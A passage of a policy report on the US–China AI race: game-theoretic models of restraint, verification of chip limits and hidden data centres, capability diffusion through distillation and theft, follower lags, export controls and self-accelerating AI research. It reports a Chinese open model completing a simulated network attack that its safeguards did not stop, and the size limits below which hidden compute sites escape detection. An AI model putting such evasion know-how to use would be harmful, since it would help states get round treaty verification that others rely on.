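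Since 8 is more than 6, both states would stop immediately if each could see the other do so. If news of a stop takes more than about 13 years on average to arrive, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. With a shorter delay, both states eventually stop in every equilibrium.

A delay of 13 years before the rival notices is only the point at which stopping first becomes worth trying. At that delay, the chance that the rival will notice before disaster strikes is just under one half. With a delay of one year, it is 93 per cent. The delays also depend on the pace of events, so if all the yearly rates were ten times as high, 13 years would become about 16 months.

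Any delay in detection also tempts each state to stop second, since the state that continues longer ends up ahead. When detection is fast, that lead is small compared with the danger of waiting, so the states exceed the limit only briefly. The excess shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

### How much trust a state needs

So far, each state has been sure that its rival would stop once it learned that the state itself had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then let each state fear that its rival is "crazy" and will never stop. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would also never stop. Trust here means the probability a state assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

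There are three zones of trust. In the example, with an average delay of ten years, they are:

- *Low trust (below 65 per cent).* The only equilibrium is to race until disaster.
- *Medium trust (65 to 83 per cent).* Both states can stop together at an agreed moment, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium because neither is willing to stop first.
- *High trust (above 83 per cent).* It pays to stop first if the rival otherwise seems set to race on. Two willing states may still race for ever, but the chance falls quickly as trust rises, and at 95 per cent trust it is at most 7 per cent.

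Faster detection lowers the trust that a state needs before stopping first is worthwhile:

| Average delay before the rival notices | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% |
| 5 years | 58% |
| 1 year | 38% |
| 3 months | 35% |
| None | 33% |

Most of the improvement comes from cutting the detection delay to about a year. Even with instant detection, states still need trust, because a state that stops cannot make an unwilling rival stop too.

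More transparency can also make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose two states have agreed to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof means a long period of extra danger, so a state may prefer to stop as agreed. Faster news shortens that period, which makes waiting more tempting, and if both states wait, neither stops. But faster news also makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

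In the example, suppose trust is 60 per cent. With a delay of 20 years, the states can stop together. With a delay of ten years they cannot, and neither will stop first, so they race until disaster. With a delay of four years, it is in a state's interest to stop first. So as better monitoring shortens the delay, cooperation breaks down and then becomes possible again. Fudenberg and Koh's own example, with a much more dangerous technology, shows the same pattern when trust is about 8 per cent.

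With the figures used here, the effect occurs only when trust is between about 50 and 70 per cent. Above that range, more transparency only helps. The effect is a reason to avoid partial monitoring when trust is moderate, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

A more doubtful assumption is that danger ends when both sides stop. If the systems they have already built remain dangerous, stopping does not remove the existing risk, so they stop only if going further would add enough to it. Sides that already face a severe risk may even race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

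### Waiting for safety research to catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the other model by Fudenberg and Koh, a pause is reversible, and systems that are ahead of safety research stay dangerous during it. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Two players who are level with each other and with safety research can develop AI at speed *g* without any danger, which is called pacing.

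Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety, no matter how far. Joint pacing is then better than joint racing if this risk is at least (1 − *g*) times the yearly growth in each player's profits when both advance at full speed. If *g* is 0.5 and that growth is 4 per cent, pacing lowers growth by 2 percentage points, so it is better when the yearly risk is 2 per cent or more.

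Pacing also becomes an equilibrium at this same 2 per cent. Below it, a player does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Above it, racing remains an equilibrium too, until the risk passes (1 − *g*) times 6 per cent, or 3 per cent. This is because a player that slows down while its rival races gives up the full 6 per cent a year that its own progress would bring, and gets no benefit from a slower rival.

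| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 3% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 3% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both players prefer pacing, and a grim trigger can support it. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.75, the two boundaries fall to 1 and 1.5 per cent, because players then give up less growth by pacing.

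The results change when players can hide their progress. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may detect a breach only after the company has built up a lead. If the risk is below 2 per cent, pacing is impossible even without secrecy, and if it is at least 3 per cent, pacing can survive any delay in detection. Between those levels, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With the same growth and discount rates as before, the limit is about three and a half years at a risk of 2.1 per cent and about 22 years at 2.5 per cent. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is barely worthwhile. If both rates were ten times as high, these limits would be a tenth as long. Joint racing remains a possible outcome at every delay.

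Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could reveal progress before release. They give METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, as an example. The equivalent between states would be foreign inspectors in each country's leading laboratories, which governments would find much harder to accept.

### What inspectors could detect

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied a proposal to fit AI chips with a secure processor that could report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. They also set out a simple test of whether two states would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *d* the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance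 that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, a state keeps the agreement as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. That chance stays close to 50 per cent if cheating is detected quickly, because the other state starts racing before the cheating state can build up much of a lead.

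The result depends heavily on the value of winning. The limit falls to 56 per cent if *W* is 2 and to 44 per cent if it is 2.5. At 2.5, even instant detection would not keep two equal states in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

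Restraint also depends on whether chips report forbidden uses or block them. If chips only report their use, a breach is soon discovered, but both states can then race with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If chips block forbidden uses, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block gains a larger advantage because its rival's chips are still restricted. Many existing chips could not support either system securely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

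Other methods could check known data centres sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the activity of a declared group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. It does not address undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to be technically feasible, partly because very few companies can make advanced chips, but they think finding hidden sites is the most likely to fail.

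The size of a hidden site largely determines whether anyone can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole site fits into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure rests on one study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

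Ownership records offer another check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. People who work at a hidden site might also report it, but nobody can say how soon.

None of this gives the detection delay that the models require, but the time a hidden site would need to break an agreement gives a rough idea. Four proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Inspectors would have to find the site before it started work under the strictest proposal. The loosest would give them years, but it would also let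 states legally train much more powerful systems.

Breaking a limit may also do little to help a state win the race. A hidden site of 100,000 H100s would have about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. Cheating on that scale seems unlikely to raise a state's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent, unless the state had also found much more efficient methods. Hidden sites do more harm to trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, a player eventually gets certain proof that its rival has stopped. Inspectors who show that all known chips are switched off still cannot prove that no hidden ones are running.

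Verification also gets harder over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, so a site too small to matter in 2026 may be large enough a few years later. If governments foresee a date after which they could no longer detect cheating, an agreement that inspectors could enforce today might unravel well before then, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a game with a known last round.

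## How the spread of capabilities changes the race

Better algorithms also let developers build AI they could not have afforded a year or two earlier, and some of these developers are in countries outside any agreement. This is one reason people say that others will get there anyway, which is the last premise of the race argument. *Diffusion* is the spread of AI capabilities from the developer that first has them to other states and groups. It weakens the case for stopping alone, since rivals may soon have the capabilities the leader gave up, and it also weakens the case for racing, since any lead may be short.

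### How capabilities spread

Capabilities spread most openly through publication. In 2017, researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Rivals can also work from incomplete information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

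Some developers release open models, meaning that they publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and modify it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it included smaller versions built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights were already public. Other Chinese companies then learned from DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some of them began building open models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to come close to the best ones.

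A company can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*. In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way, when about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's skill. It tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. Small copies also lose a good deal of skill. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored about 80 per cent, a copy close to it in size 73 per cent, and a very small one 29 per cent.

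Theft is harder to measure because the victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Neither case involved the weights of a leading model. A thief with the weights would have the whole model at once, without the losses that come with distillation.

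Researchers take knowledge with them when they move. Yang Zhilin took his doctorate in the United States and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. But few do the same. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions.

Knowing that a capability is possible can sometimes be enough for competitors to reproduce it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. Competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done it. A company that sells a product cannot hide the fact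 that it works, so keeping its methods secret does not stop capabilities from spreading this way.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag in late 2026 run from about three months to about nine. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December, that best model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Because Moonshot is Chinese, Chinese developers as a whole were at most 93 days behind on this index.

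The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 (2026) made two estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The first is retrospective, like Raschka's. The second forecasts when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had made available to selected customers in April.

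| Who is behind | What the estimate measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | General ability, looking back | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | General ability, looking back | 6 months |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cybersecurity, looking back | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese model, July 2026 (scaling01) | General ability, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
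| Two leading Chinese companies, July 2026 (scaling01) | Forecast of when they match Mythos Preview | 8.6 and 8.8 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023, with data to December 2025 (Epoch AI) | General ability, looking back | 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The choice of tests accounts for more of the difference. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about one and a half months behind on an index that gives most weight to short programming tasks and work as an agent. The longer figure in the table comes from an Epoch AI index that combines many tests and adjusts for the difficulty of each.

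Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions were public but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The short lags therefore probably understate how far behind open models are in practice.

A follower's lag can be measured backward, by the age of the leader's model it now matches, or forward, by the time it will need to match the leader's newest model. The two measures differ when the leader has just made a large advance. A follower may match the leader's model from five months ago but still need nine months to match the newest one. The claim that others will get there anyway depends on the forward lag, which is less certain because it is a forecast. Neither measure includes models that companies keep to themselves. For example, Anthropic's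 employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A government can easily get that many chips, and a small group can rent them or pay a company that runs the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card lagged the leading models by up to a year.

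### What a short lag does to the incentive to race

In the RAND model, diffusion raises *B*, the value of coming second. In the example where first place is worth 10 and the cost of racing, *c*, is 1, suppose that only *B* changes, rising from 2 to 6.

| Value of second place | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 2 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
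| *B* = 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7 | Stag hunt |

Racing still raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, but first place is now worth only 4 more than second, so the gain from racing falls from 1.6 to 0.8. That is less than the cost, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. This becomes true once *B* passes 5, although just above that point restraint needs a great deal of trust. When *B* is 6, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 40 per cent when *B* is 8.

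But diffusion also changes *c*, the danger that racing adds. If other groups will soon have dangerous systems whatever the two countries do, restraint prevents less harm. If half of the original danger would arrive anyway, *c* falls to 0.5, which is less than the gain of 0.8, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the other groups can only copy what the two countries build, *c* rises instead, because a race gives them more dangerous systems to copy. If it rises to 1.6, the trust that restraint requires falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

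Cyberattacks show how quickly the number of dangerous actors can grow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could attack a simulated company network by themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a maximum-length attempt cost about $46 with one Chinese open-weight model and just over $1 with another, compared with $85 for the American models closest to them in performance. Neither Chinese model finished the attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 later did so in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The simulated network had no defenders. Still, a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards, so safety then depends on the least careful user as well as the least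 careful developer.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A leader that holds back a dangerous model for a time therefore does some good, even if everyone has an equally capable one within a year. AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

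### Cheaper computing helps leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every developer can reach a higher level than before, so those with the most computing power can still be the first to find new capabilities even as existing ones spread widely.

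If every developer's computing power triples each year, and better algorithms also triple what each unit of it can do, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a third of the leader's computing power is six months behind, one with a tenth is a little over a year behind, and one with a hundredth is about two years behind. By the time the last of these has today's best system, the leader still has a hundred times its computing power.

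The access effect matters most for dangers that require a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. More and more groups can reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are. The performance effect matters more for the balance of power, which depends on how each state's capabilities compare with its rivals'.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. By the same calculation, a tenfold disadvantage would put a company more than a year behind. If distillation and other copying saved it two thirds of the computing power it needed, the lag would be between six and seven months, which is close to several of the measured lags. This does not prove that copying explains why the measured lags are shorter, because the growth rates are only illustrative and Chinese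 companies also make discoveries of their own.

### Whether racing speeds up rivals

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. They write that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems.

A leader that speeds up can give its rival a dangerous capability sooner, even if its lead never shrinks. Suppose the United States would reach such a capability in January 2030 at a careful pace, and China always follows six months later. If the United States hurries and reaches it in January 2028, China reaches it in July 2028, two years earlier than it otherwise would have. A government that races because it fears what its rival would do with the capability therefore brings that danger closer.

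Arbel and Tokson also make a stronger claim, that acceleration can shrink the lead. Their best evidence is o1, which showed competitors that better algorithms could bring large gains. This suited Chinese companies short of chips, since the American lead had rested mainly on computing power. But by Raschka's measure R1 was still 130 days behind at release, and later figures show no steady narrowing. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. It also points out that knowledge flows both ways. Meta reportedly had its engineers work on reproducing DeepSeek's methods after R1, and a leader with ten times the computing power can often get more out of a borrowed idea than its inventor can.

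A leader can have a reason to hurry even if its followers always stay the same number of months behind. In early 2026, open models were four months behind closed ones, a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders had improved at half the speed and the followers had stayed four months behind, the gap would have been 4 points. A state that wants much more capable systems than its rivals must therefore keep improving them quickly, even though its lead in time never grows.

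Such a state may never feel safe enough to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the further, the better". Amodei's rule that a country can slow down as far as its lead allows gives little guidance to a government that would rather extend its lead.

Defenders of the race can reply that the things AI runs on spread much more slowly than ideas. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. Electricity is different, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply and that power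 is of little use without advanced chips and memory. On present evidence, chips are a bigger obstacle for China than electricity.

### Export controls

Since 2022, the United States has tried to slow this kind of diffusion by limiting chip exports to China. Anthropic's representative told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this because it competes with Chinese developers, but others also see signs that the chip shortage is holding those developers back. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with the United States may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

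Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries, as Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted after the release of Kimi K3. Anthropic agrees that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through such loopholes and partly through distillation. The shortage of chips has also pushed them to use chips more efficiently. Moonshot AI developed its own software for getting more out of few chips, and an MIT and Google DeepMind researcher thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

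Export controls on chips, meant to keep AI capabilities from China, may have helped spread them to other countries. A company without enough chips to serve many customers loses less by giving its model away. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks this shortage partly explains China's open releases, but that the main reason is that the Chinese government does not see the danger.

The measured lag does not show whether the controls work. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025 and by about five in July 2026, so the lag did not grow under the controls. But it might have been shorter without them. At the growth rates used above, controls that turned a threefold disadvantage in computing power into a tenfold one would have added six to seven months to the lag.

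Even effective controls have two opposite effects on China's incentive to race. They make it harder for China to come first, so racing might raise its chances by only 10 percentage points instead of 20. But they also make second place worse, because China would lack the chips to use what the leader had built. If *B* falls from 6 to 2 for China, the prize for coming first rises from 4 to 8, and the gain from racing stays at 0.8. If *B* falls to 2 but the controls leak enough for racing to add the full 20 points, the gain is 1.6. China then does better by racing whatever the United States does, and the United States does better by racing in response. Leaky controls can therefore be worse for restraint than either tight controls or none.

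### What "anyway" means

People who say that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway may mean that it will do so on the same date whatever the leader does, that it will do so later, or merely that it can do so once someone else has. Suppose the leader is a year's work away from a dangerous system, a follower is six months behind the leader, and the leader stops. The follower needs six months to match what the leader already has.

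| How much the follower depends on the leader | When the follower builds the system | Delay compared with the leader's own date |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | After 18 months | 6 months |
| Works at half speed with nobody to copy | After 30 months | 18 months |
| Can only copy | Never, unless someone else leads | No fixed limit |

China is probably in the middle row, although nobody knows whether half speed is the right figure. Its companies have copied a great deal, and they would lose time if they had to test every idea themselves. But they have also found new methods, such as DeepSeek's techniques for reducing the computing power a model needs. An American pause would probably delay Chinese systems by more than the measured lag suggests, but not prevent them.

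Most other groups that might misuse AI belong in the last row. A criminal gang cannot train a leading model, and it can use one only if a company sells access, publishes the weights or has them stolen. The timing depends on what a few companies in the United States and China choose to build and release.

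## Whether the first state to arrive gains a lasting advantage

The second premise of the race argument is that a lead of a few months, which matters little in most industries, could be enough in AI for the leader to put itself permanently out of its rivals' reach. Writers on AI call this a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination".

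### From a small lead to dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this premise in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. Its main steps are:

1. AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers.
2. A developer runs many copies of them, so research speeds up, and the better systems that result speed it up again.
3. A small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.
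4. The leader turns its capability into new weapons, cyberattacks and much faster economic growth.
5. Its rivals cannot respond in time, even with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much newer technology than Iraq's won the ground war in about 100 hours.

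Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a similar path in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They fear that self-accelerating AI research could give one state a "strategic monopoly". That state might overturn the nuclear balance, or dominate by other means without upsetting it. They want states to stop one another from seeking such a monopoly, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race.

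American leaders in 2026 tend to assert that the first state to arrive will gain a lasting advantage without giving the reasoning behind it. Examples are President Trump's remark about winning AI and Hegseth's remark that in military AI "speed wins". Amodei's terms for an agreement with China imply that he too thinks AI could bring a decisive military advantage.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

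The effect of self-improvement on a lead depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart, and the leader takes a year to double its capability for the first time.

| Time each doubling takes | Leader's advantage after 1 year | After 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before | 1.4 times as capable | 8.6 times as capable |
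| Always the same | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% more than the one before | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The follower is always six months behind. If each doubling in capability takes less time than the last, those six months contain more and more progress. On these figures, capability would become infinite after five years, so something would have to slow progress before then. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the leader's advantage shrinks even though the follower stays six months behind.

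Arbel and Tokson expect doublings to get slower because AI performance has grown roughly with the logarithm of the resources put in, so each equal improvement takes several times the resources of the last. Hardware, factories and electricity would then limit a leader even if its AI had plenty of ideas. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more confident. In interviews that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in October 2026, they expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

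There is little public evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most of the available data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect work in a real laboratory. It is also unclear whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

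Google has published some of the missing data. In its October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed a person's work. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

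The company also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 per cent increase was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is far smaller than the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a decade of progress into a year.

A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, a Spanish account of the same interview, adds that he credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. He gave no measurements, and his company had a very large spending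 plan to justify to investors. But the interview covered three models besides Argon, and the pace may have picked up after September.

The two statements can also both be true, because AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that an earlier Google system, AlphaEvolve, sped up one routine used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, but that this cut total training time by only about 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of the total, and eliminating it would have saved no more than that. Likewise, if AI makes 80 per cent of research work instantaneous and people still do the rest at their old speed, research goes five times as fast, and at 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then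 very large ones as AI takes over the last human tasks, so the October figures are weak evidence about 2028.

Rivals might also steal the models that do the research. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, only the highest of which can withstand a determined attack by a leading state. AI companies are probably at level 2 or 3. A thief would gain the leader's automated researchers, although China might lack the chips to run as many of them.

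### Turning a lead into power

How large a lead a state needs to dominate its rivals is a separate question from how fast it advances. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a ladder of capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even if no single level lets a state dominate a rival one level below. A government that says it must reach some level first assumes that taking that last step matters more than the size of its lead.

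Because of nuclear weapons, a state would need a very large lead to gain a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson observe that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network that an AI could attack. Delaney considers stranger methods in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, such as swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers, and thinks they would probably miss some launchers. An attack that disabled 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's, would leave 30.

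A nuclear arsenal is better at protecting a state from conquest than at preserving peace. AI might find submarines and mobile missiles that are now safe because rivals don't know where they are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even the impression of this ability could undermine deterrence, since a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to keep them ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning. A nuclear arsenal also does little to prevent losses that are too small to justify using it. A state leading in AI could take a rival's export markets and read its diplomatic cables without giving the rival a reason to launch.

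Building things takes time as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* draws on a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubted that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, armed forces need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr adds that many advantages would take years to become tangible, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make the goods. He also expects AI to become superhuman in some fields long before others.

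Suppose the leader's AI designs a much better drone in a week, but a factory needs two years to mass-produce it. A rival six months behind in AI gets a similar design long before the leader has a drone force. If the rival can build as fast, the leader has the new drones to itself for about six months. Software avoids this production delay because a developer can copy it instantly, so a six-month lead is worth more in cyberattacks than in most other kinds of warfare.

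Arbel and Tokson conclude that a state could secure a lasting victory only by conquering its competitor, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation. American politicians who speak of winning rarely say they intend any of these things, and a leader with the means might still decide against it. Delaney points out that a state certain to win a confrontation could decide that the confrontation was not worth it. But the rival cannot count on that restraint. It is hard to see what promise the United States could make beforehand that would bind it once nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

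The argument for a lasting lead is weaker still in commerce. Customers switch between AI models based on cost and convenience, and unlike a telephone network, a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it. RAND has also described plausible futures in which countries that lose the race to advanced AI pull ahead later because they better withstand and recover from the accidents it causes.

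### Invention and adoption

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a broader argument about national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest gains come from *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which many industries can use. These gains arrive decades after the invention and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy. Spreading it depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. Ding thinks the common view that a country rises by inventing the key products of a new industry and keeping the profits overstates the importance of invention.

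One of his cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economic power. The common view would predict German dominance, because Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers to keep the machines running. If AI follows this pattern, a country could invent every important model and still fall behind one whose hospitals, factories and ministries used AI better.

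The American case has other explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued in 1990 that the country's industrial success owed much to its abundance of minerals. The United States also had a far larger home market than Germany. With so few great powers to compare, it is hard to say how much of the result came from adoption.

A second difficulty is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild them and retrain their workers. A system that can do an engineer's job from a written request needs less rebuilding and retraining, although hospitals will still want to test it and regulators may be slow to approve it. Nobody yet knows whether adoption will take a few years instead of decades.

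Ding's theory also concerns economic power over decades, whereas Aschenbrenner feared a sudden military advantage. In the First World War, German chemists' new process for fixing nitrogen from the air let the country keep making explosives after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. Germany still lost, but its enemies could not have used a theory of long-run growth to predict how long it could fight. Ding's argument is strongest in showing that a state that comes second in invention need not decline. Chinese experts seem to agree. Mazarr writes that most reports on their thinking describe a gradual competition in which use and diffusion matter as much as having the best model.

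### Racing when victory would be decisive

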